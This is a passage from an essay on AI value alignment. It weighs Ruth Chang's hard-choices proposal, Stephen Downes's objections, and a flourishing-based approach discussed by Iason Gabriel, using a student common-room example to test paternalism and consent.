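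According to the *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, Chang also objects to replacing values with measurable stand-ins, and recommends small systems that mostly process evaluative facts themselves. She argues that no stand-in can match a value across a wide range of circumstances. Hours spent together, for instance, may measure friendship reasonably well among students but badly among soldiers sharing a barracks.

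The education writer Stephen Downes replies that deep learning systems already weigh many complex possibilities, and that there is no clear answer to what human values are. His point about complexity is fair, but Chang criticises reducing considerations to one score, which a system can do even after weighing thousands of them. His doubt about values is harder to answer, because her system needs an account of human values before it can identify a hard choice.

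On Chang's approach, some wants are better than others and some are on a par, and the people concerned settle the hard choices by committing to one side. This respects their agency, but a committee that commits to productivity also decides for applicants who had no vote. People may also make a commitment because the system has shaped what they admire. A chatbot with millions of users can't consult a committee about every hard choice, although it could leave more of these choices to the user.

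### Aligning AI to facts about flourishing

Some writers want to align AI with what is good for people, regardless of what they prefer. They would use medicine, psychology and the other human sciences, as well as philosophy, to learn what is good for people. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, Iason Gabriel considered a related proposal based on goods such as health, shelter, education, autonomy and social relationships. He objected that an action can be in someone's interest even if they have no right to do it, as when a thief benefits from stealing. Defenders can reply that a system should care about the victim's good as well, but they then need a principle for cases where helping one person leaves another worse off.

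This approach makes the strongest assumption about wants, that some are better than others because of facts about human beings that no vote could change. It has an advantage in the common room example, because if evenings of R left students isolated and ill, that would count against R whether 40 or 55 of them had acquired the taste. Researchers could also check whether R has these effects by following students over several years.

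But if the students stay healthy and keep their friends, such evidence may not favour either option. Anyone who still calls F better has to explain why friendship in person matters more than skill at a game, and facts about human nature have not settled such disputes. Experts and developers would have to decide what flourishing includes and when the evidence was good enough to override a preference. The paternalism objection is therefore strongest here, especially if students could not appeal against the decision.
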